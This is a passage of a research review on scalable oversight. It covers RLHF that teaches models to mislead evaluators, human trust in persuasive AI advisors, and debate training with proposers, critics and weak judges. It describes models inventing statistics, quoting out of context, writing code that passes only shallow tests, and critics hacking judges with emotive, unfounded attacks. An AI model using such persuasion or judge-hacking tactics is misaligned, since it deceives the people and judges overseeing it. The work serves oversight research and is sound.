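In the consultancy experiments, researchers told the consultant which answer to defend and used AI judges to select and train it. In ordinary RLHF, the model chooses its own answer, and the reward comes from people's ratings or from a reward model that predicts them. As in open consultancy, approval can then rise without making the judge less accurate, as long as the model is also right more often.

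*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which works through open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Training on approval rewards both, so a developer can't tell from approval ratings alone whether a model has become more accurate or only more convincing.

### Approval rose while correctness stayed flat

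In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a gap between approval and correctness in two tasks. The first used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. A small model, Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, based on votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

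In the second task, another small model wrote Python programs to solve competition problems. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on a pilot study, in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, although a correct program had to pass all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

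For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per judgment and could see the whole story, which was far too long to read in that time. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per judgment and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
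|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that accepts the result as evidence about RLHF, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the chatbot-preference run. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the same questions at both points.

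In the first run, people were wrong on more than half of the reading questions, which is worse than chance. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection even when the model's answer was correct.

The approval and error figures also allow a rough estimate of how often judges accepted correct and wrong answers. If half of the model's answers were correct throughout, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points in the first reading run and 17 in the second. Acceptance of correct answers fell by about 10 points in the first and rose by 2 in the second. It started at only about 55% to 65%, so it had room to rise, whereas in Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiment it had almost none. The 10-point fall could be chance, but the lack of any clear gain is odd, because a model that had simply learned to argue better should have won more approval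 for its correct answers too.

One reading question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers saving money. After training, it defended the same answer with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

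Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the damage.

### The reading model saw only part of the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model under training received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still settled the questions, and found that 88.6% of those in the training set did not. The reward models received no story at all during reinforcement learning, so they could reward an argument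 for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The original paper mentioned neither restriction.

With so little information, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model is right about half the time, like a consultant assigned answers at random. So the reading experiment resembled ordinary consultancy more than its description as standard RLHF suggests.

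The critics then repeated the chatbot-preference run with four changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and gave the reward model new instructions about verified quotations. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

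They said there was no reward hacking, even without the full stories, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. That definition is narrow, since a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance is still learning to score higher with the reward model without getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues had warned about this problem.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended both restrictions. They said the reward was flawed on purpose, since real people can't check a long article in a few minutes. The judges in the debate experiments, they noted, hadn't seen the story either. They also said that many developers with limited computing power shorten their inputs.

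The point about the judge is reasonable, although judges in the debate experiments had verified quotations and often heard from an opposing debater. Shortening the model's input is harder to defend, because the model saw less of the story than the people who later evaluated it.

But the corrected run does not settle the question either, because its reward model also had access to the full story. Debate was designed for a much harder case, in which the judge can't check the answer. Neither group trained a model that could read the whole story using a reward model that couldn't. That experiment would come closest to open consultancy on a hidden-text task, and could show whether a well-informed model still learns to mislead a poorly informed judge. The critics also did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown how people would have judged their improved model.

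The programming result has held up better. The critics found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't careless.

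Still, the evidence comes from ten students and one small model, and the increase in the students' error rate was only just significant (p = 0.049). The training reward came from a fixed pair of easy tests, with no human ratings. The result is good evidence that a model trained to pass shallow checks can fool people who rely on similar checks, but weaker evidence about models trained on the judgements of people who look more closely.

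Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

### People facing a single persuader

A persuasive lone model lowers a judge's accuracy if persuasiveness helps it more with false claims than with true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how well people and models persuade others of true and false claims, without training any models. Participants answered 30 two-answer questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for, as in consultancy, and told the AI advisors they could make false statements.

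In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last of the five conversations, the advisor always disagreed with the person being advised, whose initial answer was correct about half the time. The final two columns below are calculated from the reported success rates, assuming equal numbers of true and false assignments.

| Advisor | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Average win rate | Accuracy after the conversation |
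|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 70.5% | 57.5% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 49% | 66% |

GPT-5 was the more persuasive advisor, and judges were less accurate after talking to it. We would expect this from the consultancy experiments, though here the judges were human. It also matches the 2023 results of Michael and colleagues, except that people were more persuasive than the model in that study.

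The difference in accuracy is far from certain, though. The truth advantage, the gap in success between true and false answers, was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 for people, but the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.271). GPT-5's advantage also fell just short of being significantly different from zero (p = 0.060).

People may also have had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5 for a reason unrelated to persuasiveness. When they argued against the answer they had originally given themselves, they succeeded 74% of the time with true answers and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap about the same size as GPT-5's. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. If so, GPT-5's truth advantage may be smaller because it has no such difficulty, and a more persuasive person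 who shared that difficulty might not mislead judges any more than these participants did.

The truth advantage also depended on the listener's initial confidence. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the advisor's earlier record could not distort the comparison, the AI advisors' truth advantage was about 1 point when the listener was 50% confident and about 17 points at 90%. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the listener felt least sure about, and there was no truth advantage. In the first experiment, accuracy was 51% before the final conversation and 47% after it.

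This is discouraging for supervision by people who hear only one side. They need help most on questions where they have little idea of the answer, and on those questions the AI advisor was not measurably more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. Even participants who rated their own expertise more highly were no harder to persuade.

### Accurate claims and accurate judges

Counting a persuasive model's false statements can be a misleading way to measure the harm it does. In the fourth experiment, human advisors made more false statements overall than GPT-5, yet the people they advised were probably at least as accurate as those GPT-5 advised. When arguing for a true answer, GPT-5 made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 35%. One human advisor, for example, claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. When arguing for false answers,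 GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations and human advisors in 88%.

The accuracy of a model's statements can differ from the accuracy of the evaluator's verdicts, because false statements can support a correct answer and true ones can support a wrong answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the trained model sometimes defended wrong answers with genuine passages quoted out of context. A fact-checker would have passed those quotations, but the evaluator would still have reached the wrong verdict.

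However, in the later study, Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any outright false ones in only 1.4% of conversations, although their raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading. The instructions allowed the advisors to lie, and no opponent or software checked what they said, so they had little need to be subtle. Training a model against a judge who penalised false statements would do more to encourage misleading with true ones.

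## Reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic (Wells et al., 2026)

Wen and colleagues' models chose their own answers, but no opponent argued against them. In 2026, Wells and colleagues added one, using proposer-critic debate on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning trained the proposer to make the judge accept its solutions and trained the critic to make the judge reject them. The judge stayed the same throughout.

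Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to a reading question, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. In Wells and colleagues' design, the proposer can learn to write better solutions, so they took proposer accuracy as their main measure. They expect developers to use the trained model mostly to write solutions with no debate afterwards, so users would see only the solution.

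They also considered having both models propose solutions and argue over which was better. But the two models often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Giving one model the job of criticising guaranteed a disagreement.

### The four training runs

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The proposer can factorise 360 as $2^3\times3^2\times5$, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives $4\times3\times2=24$. If it doesn't add one, it gets $3\times2\times1=6$. A critic can refute that answer by listing seven divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8), and even a weak judge can check the list. If the proposer answers 24, the critic has no true objection to the answer, but it is still rewarded only if the judge rejects the solution.

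Both debaters started from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model from Meta. In a second set of runs, the judge was the same Qwen model that the debaters started from. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard dataset of school competition problems.

| Training run | What the judge reads | What earns the proposer a reward |
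|---|---|---|
| Single model | The solution | The judge's approval |
| Two-turn debate | The solution and a critique | The judge's approval |
| Four-turn debate | The solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's final reply | The judge's approval |
| True answers | No judge | A correct answer |

The single model chooses which answer to defend, so this baseline is a trained form of open consultancy. Roger had expected open consultancy to beat debate on reading questions. Wells and colleagues expected the baseline to do worst of the four, because a weak judge would give the model unreliable rewards and the model might learn to exploit that judge. They expected the run on true answers to do best.

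In each training step, the models held eight debates on each of 64 problems. The researchers compared each solution's reward with the average for the eight solutions to the same problem, then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. They did the same separately for the critiques. The proposer learned only from differences between its solutions to the same problem, so if the judge was equally harsh on all of them, that harshness would not affect the proposer's training.

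### Better solutions and worse verdicts

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate runs did better than the single model and worse than the run on true answers, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could do little to improve its accuracy.

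By contrast, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions over time in the four-turn run, but the change was slower and smaller.

The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final reply, which the proposer could not answer. The weak judge usually sided with the critic. This judge hacking occurred while the proposer was getting better at mathematics.

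### Why solutions can improve while verdicts get worse

Let $q$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $c$ the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Judge accuracy is then

$$\alpha=qc+(1-q)(1-m)$$

A judge that rejects every solution has $c=m=0$, so its accuracy is $1-q$, the share of solutions that are wrong. If training raises the proposer's accuracy from 60% to 80%, this judge's accuracy falls from 40% to 20%, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

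The same effect occurs in milder cases. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\alpha=(1-m)+q(c+m-1)$$

Suppose $c$ and $m$ stay fixed as solutions improve. If $c+m$ is less than 1, the judge is better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, so its accuracy falls. A lenient judge, with $c+m$ greater than 1, becomes more accurate even though its judgement has not improved.

The proposer's average reward, if it gets 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, is

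$$R=qc+(1-q)m=m+q(c-m)$$

Writing more correct solutions raises this reward as long as $c$ is greater than $m$. The table applies both formulas to four invented judges as the share of correct solutions rises from 60% to 80%.

| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 40% → 20% | 0 → 0 |
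| Rejects almost everything | 10% | 2% | 45% → 28% | 0.068 → 0.084 |
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 30% | 76% → 78% | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 60% → 80% | 1 → 1 |

A proposer can learn nothing from a judge who rejects everything, because every solution earns the same reward. The judge in the second row is almost as harsh and is wrong most of the time by the end, but it is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. The proposer therefore earns more reward on average by solving the problem, even though it loses nearly every debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, likewise says of its own experiments that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, as with an imperfect reward model in ordinary training.

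Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed theoretically how a model learns from an unreliable grader. In their analysis, correct solutions gradually replace wrong ones if $c-m$ is positive, training has no systematic effect if it is zero, and training makes the model worse if it is negative. They tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when $c-m$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

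A small positive difference slows learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a model needs about twice as many steps when $c-m$ is 0.5 as with a perfect grader. For the judge who rejects almost everything, the difference is only 0.08. If 60% of solutions were correct and the proposer made eight attempts at a problem, that judge would reject all eight more than half the time. When that happened, the proposer would learn nothing from those attempts.

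The theory predicts the direction of learning from the error rates at a given moment, but in a debate those rates keep changing. The proposer can also raise its reward by making wrong solutions more convincing, which increases $m$. If the critic became better at discrediting correct solutions than wrong ones, $c$ would fall below $m$ and the proposer's accuracy would decline. The continued rise in proposer accuracy suggests that this had not happened by the end of these runs, but longer training could turn out differently.

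The rising share of correct solutions also can't fully explain the Llama judge's loss of accuracy. The judge's verdicts got worse, because it rejected a growing proportion of the correct solutions, and having more correct solutions does not by itself raise that proportion. The proposer's improvement then made the loss of accuracy larger, since a judge that tends to reject correct solutions makes more errors when more solutions are correct.

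### Which accuracy a developer needs

Wells and colleagues suggest that a developer who only wants good solutions might accept a decline in the judge's accuracy. If the developer discards the critic and the judge after training, the critic's unfair attacks never reach a user. By this standard, debate with the weak judge succeeded.

The developer may not be able to discard the critic so easily if it shares weights with the proposer. In their own 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues saved memory by training one set of weights to play both roles. A model trained to make unfounded criticisms as the critic might also make them in other work, such as reviewing code. Neither group tested whether this happens.

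Judge accuracy matters if the developer wants to keep using debate to check answers after training, because a judge who rejects most correct solutions is little help in deciding which ones to trust. It also matters for monitoring the training. On a task with no answer key, the developer can see how often the judge accepts solutions but not how many are correct. In the four-turn run, a falling acceptance rate would probably have made the proposer look like it was failing when it was improving. The developer could check for this problem by regularly testing the judge on questions with known answers, provided the critic behaves the same way on those questions as on the rest.

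### Whether the rules of the game are to blame

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the debate. The critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to admit that a solution is correct, and it also speaks last. They saw the same behaviour with both judges, although it developed more slowly with the stronger one. They expect these rules to cause similar problems with other models and tasks.

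The reward rule becomes more harmful as the proposer improves. If the critic objects only to real errors and the judge believes every objection, the critic wins $1-q$ of its debates, where $q$ is the share of solutions that are correct. That is 40% when 60% of solutions are correct and 10% when 90% are. The critic can win more only by misleading the judge into rejecting correct solutions, which make up an increasing share of its training. So even a critic that begins by finding real errors has a growing incentive to invent them.

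The evidence on speaking last is more mixed. A critic that agrees first and attacks later needs the final turn, but harsh language can sway a judge at any point. The researchers didn't test debates where the proposer spoke last, so they can't say how much of the damage came from the order of turns. Kenton and colleagues kept both rules in their main design and avoided a similar collapse by limiting the critic's words. Their models and problems were different, but their result suggests that the two rules don't make the failure inevitable.

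To repair the game, Wells and colleagues propose penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded, and having both models write their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements would stop the critic from saving its attack until the proposer can't prepare a reply. The penalty is harder to get right because someone has to decide whether the criticism was unfounded. If the same weak judge decides, the critic can try to win that argument in the same way. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such repairs would produce a sound debate game or only lead to subtler failures.

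### How far to trust the comparison with the single model

The proposer's advantage over the single-model baseline was measured with one random seed. The researchers say their other experiments gave consistent results, but they had not repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They estimate that a 100-step run costs about $250 and that running four set-ups three times each would cost roughly $3,000. Without those repeats, nobody knows how much the gap between debate and the baseline would vary by chance.

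They also say they were partly aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the single model, so some of debate's lead could come from better instructions. The debaters' instructions included a note encouraging them to seek the truth, and the researchers had not tested debate without it. They also had not compared the trained critic with an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment found the two about equally useful in its best-of-N experiments.

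The choice of problems is another weakness. Kenton and colleagues note that before any debate training, the Qwen model could already solve most of MATH and correctly judge most of its own solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words, which made it weaker. Part of the rise in proposer accuracy may therefore come from learning to fit solutions within this limit. That would not explain why debate beat the single model, since the experiment was meant to compare the same model under different rewards, but it makes the experiment a poor test of whether debate can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

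The critic's behaviour is better established than debate's lead because it appeared with two very different judges, was visible in the transcripts, and went against the result the researchers hoped for. Unlike Arnesen and colleagues' debaters, the critic could win without defending an alternative answer, and no software checked what it said.

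## Debate training at Google DeepMind (Kenton et al., 2026)

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the same incentive and the same last word as Wells and colleagues had, but their judge's performance did not decline. They also repeated their main runs, so this is probably the best evidence so far on what reinforcement learning does in a debate. However, their result depends on a limit to how much the critic could write.

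### How the training works

A single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both the proposer and the critic, with separate instructions for each role. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The problems are competition mathematics like that of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), so the researchers could check the final answers automatically.

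The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Each player's reward is its share of the votes. Both players can first reason at any length in a hidden section, but the critic's visible response is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

Each training example updates only one role. To train the critic, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it, and each critique gets its own eight votes. The update makes the more successful critiques more likely and treats the solution as fixed.

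The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, a single model was rewarded for winning the judge's approval, with no critic. In the other, the model was rewarded for a correct final answer, with no judge. They trained the debaters four times, once with each word limit and once with different instructions for the critic. They ran the training for the judge's approval three times and the training for correct answers once.

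The default instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm a solution if it found no real flaw. The alternative instructions told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by late training it rarely did under either set of instructions, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

### Measuring the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient

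The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of accuracy. The MCC combines four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts ($TP$) or rejects ($FN$), and wrong solutions that it accepts ($FP$) or rejects ($TN$).

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FN\times FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

Suppose two judges see the same 200 solutions, of which 150 are correct.

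| | Attentive judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted ($TP$) | 114 | 147 |
| Correct solutions rejected ($FN$) | 36 | 3 |
| Wrong solutions accepted ($FP$) | 12 | 45 |
| Wrong solutions rejected ($TN$) | 38 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.47 | 0.18 |

For the credulous judge, the calculation is

$$\frac{147\times5-3\times45}{\sqrt{150\times50\times192\times8}}=\frac{600}{3394}\approx0.18$$

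Both judges are right 152 times out of 200, but the credulous judge catches only five of the 50 wrong solutions. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC for this reason. The coefficient is high only when the judge does well in all four cells, whereas accuracy can be misleadingly high when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

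The coefficient is also closely related to what the proposer can learn. If $c$ and $m$ are again the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, $q$ is the share of solutions that are correct and $a$ is the share that the judge accepts overall, the formula becomes

$$\text{MCC}=(c-m)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{a(1-a)}}$$

It therefore has the same sign as $c-m$, which in Rad and colleagues' analysis determines whether training makes the model better or worse.

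The coefficient still depends partly on the share of solutions that are correct. If that share rose from 75% to 90%, the attentive judge's coefficient would fall from 0.47 to 0.34, even if the judge treated correct and incorrect solutions as before.

### Training with and without a critic

When the model trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell too. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher level and plateaued about 40% of the way through training, and the judge's MCC remained stable.

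| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Single model, judge's approval | 72.6% |
| Debate, judge's approval | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers shows roughly how much a perfect judge could have achieved. Debate closed this share of the gap between the single model and that standard:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx45\%$$

The 45% corresponds to a gain of only 2.1 points, and it is sensitive to small errors. It would have been 37% if the one run on true answers had peaked a point higher, and 57% if it had peaked a point lower. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of debate's lead. They also picked each run's peak after the fact. This slightly favours debate, because its plateau offers more chances to pick a lucky high point than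 a run that peaks and falls.

In another way, comparing peaks favors the single model. Stopping at the peak requires an answer key, and without one a developer would see only the reward, which was still rising. The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because the single model then lost much of what it had learned, while the debate-trained model did not. However, debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, and it also requires the model to write critiques.

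A problem from late in the single model's training shows how the judge failed. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 is done. The model had to count the possible orders for typing the rest. It counted $2^7=128$ combinations, since any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, and assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. But letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. Allowing for this gives the correct answer, 704. The model followed its short argument with many assurances that its answer was right, and the judge repeated the false assumption and accepted the answer.

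By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the single model's solutions contained text meant to influence the judge rather than solve the problem. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, such tactics did not become dominant, although the proposer still relied on shortcuts. In one debate, the problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower bound for one quantity, assumed that the numbers could reach it, and answered about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that no three positive numbers reach that bound. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the proposer's answer that a judge might easily have missed the mistake.

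Debate training maintained the judge's performance but did not improve it, whereas Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. had found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Maintaining performance may still have been an achievement, since both debaters were training to win the judge's votes, and a better proposer's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. When a model was trained on the same judge's approval without an opponent, the judge's verdicts became much less informative.

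The researchers also found that learning to please a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. The model trained on true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, while the gap was smaller in both conditions with a judge. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the single model started exploiting the judge sooner. They don't fully understand the pattern, but suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from the few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

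### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This was a worse result than in Wells and colleagues' work, where the proposer kept improving. A judge that rejected every solution would stop the proposer from learning, but that alone wouldn't make the proposer less accurate. The judge may have come to favour wrong solutions, or training as the critic may have damaged the weights that the two roles shared.

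This leads Kenton and colleagues to think that, with current models and rules, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. The main result applies to a game that the researchers had already rebalanced after seeing the critic win by exploiting the judge, so it is not evidence that competition alone keeps debaters honest.

Kenton et al. attribute the imbalance to the order of play. The critic reads the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack the critic chooses. The researchers want this imbalance to some extent, because they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They therefore see the critic as a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, whatever the truth, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer learns to write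 correct solutions.

The trained critic often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it fell short of this ideal by also quibbling over the wording of problems, using bold type and capitals, and insisting that the judge had to reject the solution. When allowed 150 words, it was more aggressive than under tighter limits and sometimes came to dominate the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The word limit therefore contained the critic's judge hacking but did not eliminate it.

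A word limit can also keep out good criticism. A critic can refute the claim that 360 has six divisors by listing seven, which takes far fewer than 50 words, but explaining a subtle mistake in the middle of a long proof may take several hundred. The runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy, so the tightest limit does not appear to have reduced accuracy on these problems. It could do more harm on tasks such as reviewing a large program, where the critic may have to explain how several distant parts interact.

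A developer with no answer key could still use the rewards to detect the extreme failure, in which the critic wins nearly every debate. A critic that wins somewhat too often is harder to detect, because the solutions might be bad enough to justify its wins. The researchers hope that stronger judges or better rules will eventually allow longer exchanges, and they regard the critic's behaviour as one of the main unsolved problems.

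### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The judge in the main experiment could reason at length and often did much of the mathematics itself. To test a judge that had to rely more on the debaters, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

The weakened judge's MCC declined under all three formats, most when the proposer trained alone, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critic. The proposer's accuracy was likewise worst when it trained alone and best with the rebuttal, where it nearly matched the accuracy reached under the ordinary judge with a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped, perhaps because that judge's performance was already holding up.

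Arnesen and colleagues had found no benefit from replies on reading questions, where the judge could rely on verified quotations. A weak judge of mathematics has no such quotations, so replies may help it more. In one debate, the critic vaguely questioned a correct piece of calculus, the proposer explained why the calculation was standard, and the weakened judge accepted the solution.

The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, so the benefit may have come from the order of turns rather than from what the proposer wrote. Many arguments were poor, with the critic frequently inventing errors and the proposer responding with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with the rebuttal than without it. Kenton et al. call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say that neither player learned to argue the way they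 had hoped.

The experiment also suggests that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start. The weakened judge with a rebuttal and the ordinary judge with only a critic started at different levels but declined at similar rates, and training with them led to similar accuracy.

### Players instructed to mislead

The researchers then told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it did so, though often clumsily, jumping suddenly to answers that its calculations did not support, and its accuracy started far below normal. As training continued, the proposer began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a normally instructed model.

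This happened even without a critic, so debate doesn't explain why the instruction was overridden. Debate's advantage came later, as in the main experiment, when the single model began to exploit the judge and the debate-trained model held up better. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win the judge's approval with a correct solution than with a convincing wrong one.

In one run with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge often believed they were real, which made its verdicts less accurate. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as when only the proposer was told to mislead.

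Instructing a model to give wrong answers is a mild test, because nothing in its earlier training inclines it to give them. Kenton and colleagues leave it to later work to test models that have learned to mislead. They also warn that two players who were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so they would start debate training before models become misaligned.

### Whether the players had stopped improving

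If the proposer and critic improve equally, each may keep winning the same share of debates, so rewards alone can't show whether they are still learning. The researchers therefore used a cross-play test, matching saved copies of one player with slightly earlier and later copies of the other.

Suppose the proposer saved at 30% of training wins 60% of its debates against the critic saved at the same point, but 66% against the critic saved at 25%. The critic must have improved between those two points, even if the proposer's win rate in ordinary self-play was 60% at both.

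In the run with a 100-word limit, the critic improved consistently for about the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither showed steady progress. The researchers also saw no clear sign of cycling, where each new tactic beats the last one but loses to an older one. These results fit with accuracy levelling off at about the same point, but they don't explain why debate training levelled off below the accuracy that training on true answers reached.

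### Paying the critic for the truth

One possible explanation is that the critic couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones. To test this, the researchers trained only the critic, on solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the correct answers to set its reward.

In one version, the critic earned a reward for classifying each solution correctly itself. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so it could recognise errors. In the other version, it earned a reward only if it led the judge to the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this version.

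So even a model that can recognise a correct solution, and has every incentive to say so, may struggle to convince a weaker judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have been hard to sway. That would also have made it harder to mislead, which might have helped protect it from the critic's bluffs in the main experiment.

The scoring also made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether every step was sound. Even if the critic found a real error, the answer might still be right, and the judge would have to solve the problem alone to find out. Debate should help most when the judge can decide the question by checking one disputed step, which was often not possible under this rule.

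The researchers also tried to protect the judge without training a second player. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led the model to exploit it faster, because the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the judge's performance still declined. In preliminary runs, adding an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic, so the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's experiments cast doubt on that conclusion.

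## Whether optimising the opponent matters (Gould et al., 2026)

Adding a critic to training shows the judge an objection it would not otherwise have seen, and it teaches the critic which objections win. Either effect could explain why debate training at Google DeepMind held up better than training a single model. If the objection alone is enough, a developer can use any capable model as a fixed critic and never reward it for fooling the judge.

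Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment separated the two effects in 2026 using best-of-N selection, which let them optimise one player without optimising the other. Khan and colleagues had used the same method to study judge accuracy, but Gould and colleagues measured proposer accuracy.

### Passing scores back up a tree

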